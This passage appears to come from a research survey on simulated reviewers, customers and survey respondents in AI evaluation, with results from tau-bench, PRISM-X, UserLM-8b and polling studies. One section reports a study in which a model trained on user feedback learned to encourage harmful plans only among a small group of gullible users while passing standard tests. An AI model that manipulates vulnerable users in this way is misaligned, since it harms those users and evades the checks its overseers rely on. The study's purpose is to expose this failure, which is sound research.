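Simulating two reviewers with copies of one consistent model would make the second reviewer look useless. Even using different models may lead us to underestimate the value of adding people, because people's errors seem to overlap less. Kohli's effective numbers were 4.0 to 5.8 for human raters and 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. But a simulated reviewer that is more consistent or better informed than real ones would make each individual check look too reliable.

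A test with simulated judges can therefore show that a procedure fails under stated assumptions about its reviewers, and it can compare procedures cheaply. A failure that persists across several models and levels of noise is a good reason to change the procedure or test it on people. Success is weaker evidence, since the single GPT-4 prompt in AlpacaFarm did not reveal over-optimization and wrongly ranked best-of-1,024 above PPO, even though it agreed with people as often as they agreed with each other.

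Researchers need some real reviewers to estimate how often human oversight would fail. If several people checked the same outputs, and checked some of them twice, researchers could measure how often each person errs, how consistent each person is, and how often different people make the same mistakes. They could then adjust the simulated reviewers to match these results and test the oversight procedure on many more outputs than people could check. They would need a separate sample of human reviews for deliberately deceptive outputs, because reviewers who make independent mistakes on ordinary outputs may all fall for the same deception.

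## Simulated users and respondents in testing and preference elicitation

Developers often test AI agents that carry out tasks for people, such as changing a flight booking, by having a second language model play the customer. Researchers also ask simulated people what they want from a product, a policy or an AI system. An agent looks better than it is when the simulated customer is too easy to deal with, and simulated respondents who agree with each other too much can hide what many real people want.

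### Simulated customers

τ-bench is a test for customer service agents in which a language model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop. The agent passes a task if the company's database ends up in the expected state. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer on all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent was OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in every case.

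The agent passed 63.6% of tasks when people played the customer. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, passing up to 77.8%. The table compares the messages people wrote with those GPT-4o wrote as the customer.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite (for example, "please" or "thanks") | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Uncertain | 7.3% | 14.6% |
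| Changing to another request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. A person playing the customer took eight turns, giving each detail only when the agent asked for it. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences and finished in three turns.

Simulated customers also rate agents more favorably than people do. When GPT-5.1 rated the conversations that people had taken part in, its scores exceeded theirs by 55% of the scale's length for the agent's human-likeness and by 18% for overall performance. Whether a conversation passed or failed was also a poor measure of satisfaction. People considered 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and a third of the passing ones at best partly successful.

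Some of the gap in pass rates may come from having participants play the role of customers. A participant who misreads the instructions can cause a failure that a real customer, who knows what they want, would not. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users on τ-bench's shopping tasks. The user was at fault in 62.2% of the conversations with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users.

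Seshadri and colleagues also tested whether simulated users represent some groups better than others. They chose 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, measured by how often GPT-4o succeeded in five runs when it played both agent and customer. Its success rates ran from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points, so the simulated average was 50%. People from four countries then did the same tasks with the same agent. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34. The last column is the average gap between human and simulated success rates at the same level of difficulty.

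| | Success rate | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| US, White speakers of Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, Black speakers of African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

Across all ages in the US, speakers of Standard American English had a success rate of 50.6% and a gap of 11.7 points, while speakers of African American Vernacular English had a success rate of 39.4% and a gap of 20.3 points. The difference between dialects was statistically significant, but the differences between countries were not. The dialect difference was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 19 points, although that group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English.

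The average of 50.6% is almost the same as the simulated 50% because the simulation's errors cancel out. At a typical level of difficulty, the simulation was off by nearly 12 points. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with Americans.

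The way the researchers chose the tasks probably exaggerates these gaps. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing it five times out of five, so some of the "0%" tasks were probably easier than they looked. The choice of tasks can't explain the difference between dialects, because every group did tasks from the same set. The simulated results were also the same for every group, so they can't match two groups whose success rates differ by 11 points.

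### Shifted averages and missing variety

A simulation can give the wrong success rate because its users differ from real people on average or because they are too similar to each other. Suppose an agent needs five messages to finish a task, and a third of customers give up after two messages, a third after six and a third after ten. The agent then succeeds with two thirds of them.

| Simulated customers give up after | Average patience | Variety | Success rate |
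|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6 or 10 messages | Right | Right | 67% |
| Always 6 messages | Right | None | 100% |
| 6, 10 or 14 messages | Too high | Right | 100% |

Making every customer less patient would correct the third simulation. In the second, the success rate would drop from 100% to 0% once patience fell below five messages.

Most of Zhou and colleagues' measures compare averages, such as the share of polite messages, so they mainly detect the third kind of error. Even averages are hard to correct with instructions. When the team told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

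In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared whole distributions of behaviour. They took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and gave each of 24 simulators the same goals as the real users. A language model described how each user made requests, gave background and responded to the assistant. Software then sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters.

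Forward KL is high when a simulator misses things people do, and reverse KL is high when it does things people rarely do. The first row of the table compares the real users with other real users who had similar goals.

| | Coding, forward | Coding, reverse | Writing, forward | Writing, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.260 | 0.256 | 0.482 | 0.471 |
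| GPT-5.4 | 0.261 | 0.265 | 0.482 | 0.489 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.435 | 0.427 | 0.598 | 0.610 |

Forward and reverse KL are nearly equal for these simulators. If the simulators only varied too little, forward KL should be clearly larger than reverse KL. For example, when people split 50/50 between two behaviours and a simulator splits 90/10, forward KL is 0.51 and reverse KL is 0.37. The simulators must therefore also be replacing human behaviours with others. On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed terse, businesslike messages and commands, and added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm.

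Using several simulators helps only a little, because most of them behave alike. Randomly choosing Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 for each conversation reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence on coding from 0.246 to 0.226.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence of missing variety. They had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four AI models about several kinds of subject, such as their values or their emotional wellbeing. GPT-4o then played the part of each person in the same task, using a profile of them. For every pair of users, the team measured how far apart their messages were in meaning. The simulated users' messages were more alike. For each kind of subject, there was a cutoff distance below which the share of simulated pairs was more than 90 percentage points higher than the share of human pairs. The loss of variety was greatest for emotional wellbeing,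 where people differed most.

The users GPT-4o simulated from the profiles therefore varied much less than the people the profiles described. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) found that simulated coding users also behaved alike when given randomly chosen personas. Giving simulators attributes taken from real conversations worked much better.

### Training on real users' messages

If post-training makes simulated users so similar, a model trained only to imitate users should vary more. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, tested this with UserLM-8b. They trained the Llama3-8b base model with a likelihood objective on the users' side of about 344,000 conversations with ChatGPT. Each example began with a short summary of what the user wanted, and the model also learned when to end a conversation.

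UserLM-8b predicted users better than the ordinary tuned Llama or the base model did. Its cross-entropy on a separate set of conversations was 2.0 nats per token, compared with 3.6 for the tuned Llama and 3.7 for the base model. Starting from a base model worked better than starting from a tuned one. UserLM-8b's opening messages also had almost the same variety of words as people's, scoring 94.6% compared with 94.0% for people and 74.4% for GPT-4o.

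An assistant running GPT-4o scored 74.6% on mathematics and programming tasks when GPT-4o also played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Conversations ranged from 2.1 to 6.7 turns with UserLM-8b as the user, compared with 4.0 to 5.4 with GPT-4o.

No people did these tasks for comparison, so a lower score is not necessarily more realistic. UserLM-8b conveyed about 76% of the information in the goal, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and often added demands that were not in the goal. Real users also omit information and add demands, but a small model may do so by mistake.

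Zhou and colleagues' results give reason to suspect that UserLM-8b makes mistakes when simulating customers. On the customer service tasks, its overall similarity to people was 62.0 out of 100, below GPT-4o's 71.2. It opened some conversations by claiming to be the service agent, though it was playing the customer. The agent's pass rate was lower with UserLM-8b than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to UserLM-8b's difficulty in following complex instructions.

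The results are better on ordinary conversations. UserLM-8b diverged least from real users among the 24 simulators that Mehri and colleagues tested on writing tasks, with a forward KL of 0.392, though some of the test conversations may have been in its training data. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) also rated it the best simulator overall but found that it missed how behaviour changes with the task. For example, real users express sadness more often when they ask for songs and poems than when they ask for brand names. Imitation training has therefore restored much of the variety in users' wording, but a model can have the right variety overall and still produce it in the wrong situations.

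### When harm falls on a few users

An average success rate can hide serious harm to a small group. If an agent badly misleads 2% of users and serves everyone else well, its success rate is still 98%. A test with 100 randomly chosen people has a 13% chance of including nobody from that group. If the test uses 100 simulated users instead, and only one in 1,000 simulated users resembles that group, the chance of missing it rises to 90%.

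Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training can produce this kind of harm. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval and disapproval from simulated users, some of whom talked to it as they would to a therapist. Most of these users approved of sound advice. A minority, whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, approved when it encouraged harmful plans such as drug use.

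Even when vulnerable users were only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Suppose the model earns an extra reward g for misleading a vulnerable user and loses c for misleading anyone else. If it can't tell users apart, misleading everyone raises its average reward only when 0.02g is greater than 0.98c, which requires g to be more than 49 times c. But a model that can identify the vulnerable users can mislead only them, which raises its reward whenever g is above zero, however small the group.

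Standard tests did not reveal the change. After training with 2% vulnerable users, the model's scores on public tests of flattery and toxicity were no different from before. Adding safety examples to the training data improved scores on such tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

Simulated vulnerable users may be easier to recognise than real ones because a single language model wrote all their descriptions. The results held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, but the researchers did not test real users. Their method is still a good model for testing because they deliberately included the rare group. A developer can simulate hundreds of users with a known vulnerability and report the results for that group separately. This doesn't work for a vulnerability that nobody has thought of, so developers also need varied real users.

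### How many respondents a simulator replaces

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* measures how much information is added by the apparently very large and inexpensive samples that simulated respondents offer, using the same ratio as for the panels of judges in the previous section. If G is the average squared error of a simulator's predicted shares and V is the average squared error from asking one random person, the simulator is worth r = V/G respondents, because asking n people reduces the error to V/n.

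The study asked 16 models to predict the percentage of people who chose each option on 961 questions from seven survey programmes. The models' predictions were as accurate as surveying between 6 and 23 people. Predicting an even split for every question was as accurate as surveying 4 people, and using another population's real answers to the same question was as accurate as surveying 10. The models' range rose to between 7 and 49 people on 250 questions from polls taken after their training, probably because most of these polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models do better.

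Overconfidence accounts for part of the error in small models. For three open models, the researchers used the probabilities of the answer letters instead of stated percentages. The raw probabilities were only as useful as answers from 1.3 to 3.9 respondents, and less useful than assuming an even split across the options. Flattening the probabilities, and correcting how often the models chose options such as "don't know", raised this to between 6 and 7 respondents.

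On an evenly divided yes-or-no question, the standard error is √(0.25/1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, for 1,000 real respondents and √(0.25/23), or 10.4 points, for 23. A researcher who treated 1,000 answers from the best simulator as real would report a 95% margin of error of about 3 points, when the margin for 23 respondents, about 20 points, would be more realistic. Collecting more simulated answers would shrink the reported margin but not the simulator's error. If the 1,000 simulated answers split 95/5, the calculated standard error would be only 0.7 points, so answers that vary too little also make the results look more precise.

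Adding simulated answers to real ones can even make an estimate worse. The best way to combine n real respondents with a simulator worth r is to count the simulator's prediction as r extra people, which gives an estimate worth n + r. With 100 real respondents and the best simulator, that is 123. But counting 1,000 simulated answers as 1,000 people gives an average squared error of

(100V + 1,000² × V/23) / 1,100² = 0.036V,

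which makes the combined estimate worth only 28 respondents. The researcher would have done much better to discard the simulated answers.

These values are averages, so they don't guarantee accuracy on any one question. The best simulator was worth at least 22 respondents on three quarters of the questions, but the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of its total squared error. It was worth only 13 to 17 respondents on the surveys from Africa and Latin America and on a set of questions from many countries.

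### Why real answers help more than extra models

All 16 models combined were equivalent to only 25 respondents, compared with 23 for the best model alone. If the models' errors had been unrelated, the combination would have been equivalent to 207. When the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second-best model was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time.

Real answers to other questions in the same survey helped much more. The table shows results for the strongest simulator, Claude Fable 5.2, on 246 questions from a weekly American poll.

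| Information used | Worth in respondents |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 31.2 |
| The question and 12 other models' predictions | 32.7 |
| The question and real results for 3 others | 38.5 |
| The question and real results for 10 others | 45.3 |
| The question and real results for half the survey | 50.5 |

When errors overlap heavily, extra models are nearly useless but real answers are valuable. Suppose two errors have the same average squared size G and a correlation of ρ. If they come from two models answering one question, averaging the predictions leaves a squared error of G(1 + ρ)/2. If they come from one model answering two related questions, and the real answer to one is known, the researcher can subtract the known error from the other prediction, which leaves a squared error of 2G(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.8, the estimate is equivalent to 1.1 times as many respondents with the second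 model and 2.5 times as many with the real answer.

For example, suppose a model predicts that 60% of all adults and 66% of young adults support a policy. If a poll finds that only 50% of all adults do, the corrected estimate for young adults is 56%. For demographic and political groups like this, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were as accurate as polling 27 group members when it had no real data, and 116 with this correction. Putting the overall poll result in its prompt instead raised the figure to 163. Using the overall result as the estimate for every group, without a model, was as accurate as polling 15 members.

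A survey with a fixed budget should still put every question to some people. With an average of 50 interviews per question, asking 50 people every question and adding the simulator was worth 81 respondents, compared with 72 for asking 100 people half the questions and using their answers to predict the rest.

The measure also works for preferences between AI answers. On 130 prompts with four possible responses each, 12 models individually ranged from the equivalent of 5 human raters to the equivalent of 14, and all 12 together were equivalent to 16.

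### Stable answers that depend on the model

Trusting a model because it keeps giving the same answer is risky, though researchers may be tempted to do so when there is no published survey of a preference to compare with. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) show why in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*. They asked nine open models how likely a traveller was to choose each of 300 American airports as a destination, and repeated each request up to 20 times. They also tested choices of restaurants and household products.

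Each model soon converged on a stable set of top destinations, but the set differed between models. The Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters gave the same top destination for only 6 of 20 traveller descriptions, and the 70-billion and 8-billion models did so for only 1. Switching between the 8-billion model and either larger one changed the predicted distribution more than changing the traveller's age or education did.

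The models disagreed here, although they had made similar errors in the survey study. The long list of airports leaves far more room for disagreement than a few survey options, and the models may have seen less public data about such choices. Huang and colleagues did not collect human choices, so nobody can tell which model was closest to people or whether any model varied too little. Repeating a request to one model shows how consistent that model is, but not how much the answer would change with another model.

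### Group decisions

Whether a simulator that understates disagreement does harm depends on how a group uses its answers. Suppose 55% of a town's residents want a new park and 45% want a library, but simulated residents split 95/5. By the respondent measure, that prediction is only as accurate as a survey of 1.5 people, yet a majority vote would choose the park either way. Now suppose the town chooses the option with the highest average rating, and residents rate their favourite 10 out of 10, the other option 0, and a small park with a reading room 8. The real residents' ratings would favour the small park with a reading room, which averages 8 against 5.5 for the new park, but the simulated ratings would favour the new park, which averages 9.5.

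| Decision rule | Residents, 55/45 | Simulation, 95/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Build what the majority wants | Park | Park |
| Divide £1 million in proportion to support | £550,000 for the park, £450,000 for the library | £950,000 for the park, £50,000 for the library |
| Reconsider the park if over a quarter want the library | Reconsider | Go ahead |
| Choose the highest average rating | Small park with reading room (8, against 5.5 for the park) | Park (9.5, against 8 for the compromise) |

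The simulation gets the majority vote right but fails under the other three rules, which all depend on the size of the minority.

A simulated majority vote can produce the wrong winner even when each persona correctly gives its group's most common answer. Suppose a town is choosing between a library and a park. 60% of residents live in the centre, where 55% want the library, and 40% live in the suburbs, where 30% want it. Overall, 45% want the library (0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.30), so the park should win. But every simulated resident of the centre votes for the library and every simulated suburban resident votes for the park, so the library wins with 60%.

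A simulator with errors this large can easily pick the wrong side of a close vote. If the best simulator's errors followed a bell curve with a standard error of 10.4 points, it would pick the right side of a 55/45 split about 68% of the time. Because a few questions cause most of its error, it would probably do better on a typical question and much worse on some.

PRISM-X gives some evidence on real group choices, because its participants ranked the four AI models they had talked to. When GPT-4o imitated the participants, the models' overall scores correlated with those from the real participants at 0.98 to 0.99. One version of the simulation ranked the models in the same overall order as the participants did, while another swapped the top two, whose scores were close.

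The simulation was much worse at predicting individual choices. When it ranked existing conversations, it picked the participant's favourite model 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When it also held the conversations itself, the figure fell to 32.3%. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. The simulated users who held their own conversations also favoured the model that came first in 44.9% of cases and the last in 7.2%, while people showed little such bias. Kirk and colleagues randomised the order, so this bias should have largely cancelled out in the overall ranking, but it could decide the result of a vote with a fixed order.

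Simulated people may be even less suitable for deciding what a group should discuss. When Kirk and colleagues' simulated users chose their own topics, they favoured general policy debates such as remote work and universal basic income. Only real participants raised certain divisive subjects, including abortion and the conflict between Israel and Palestinians. A simulated citizens' assembly could therefore reach agreement partly because nobody raised the hardest disputes. The simulated users were also more agreeable, scoring 3.4 out of 10 for flattery and unwarranted agreement, compared with 1.2 for people, but they were talking to an AI assistant, so the study doesn't show how readily they would agree with one another.
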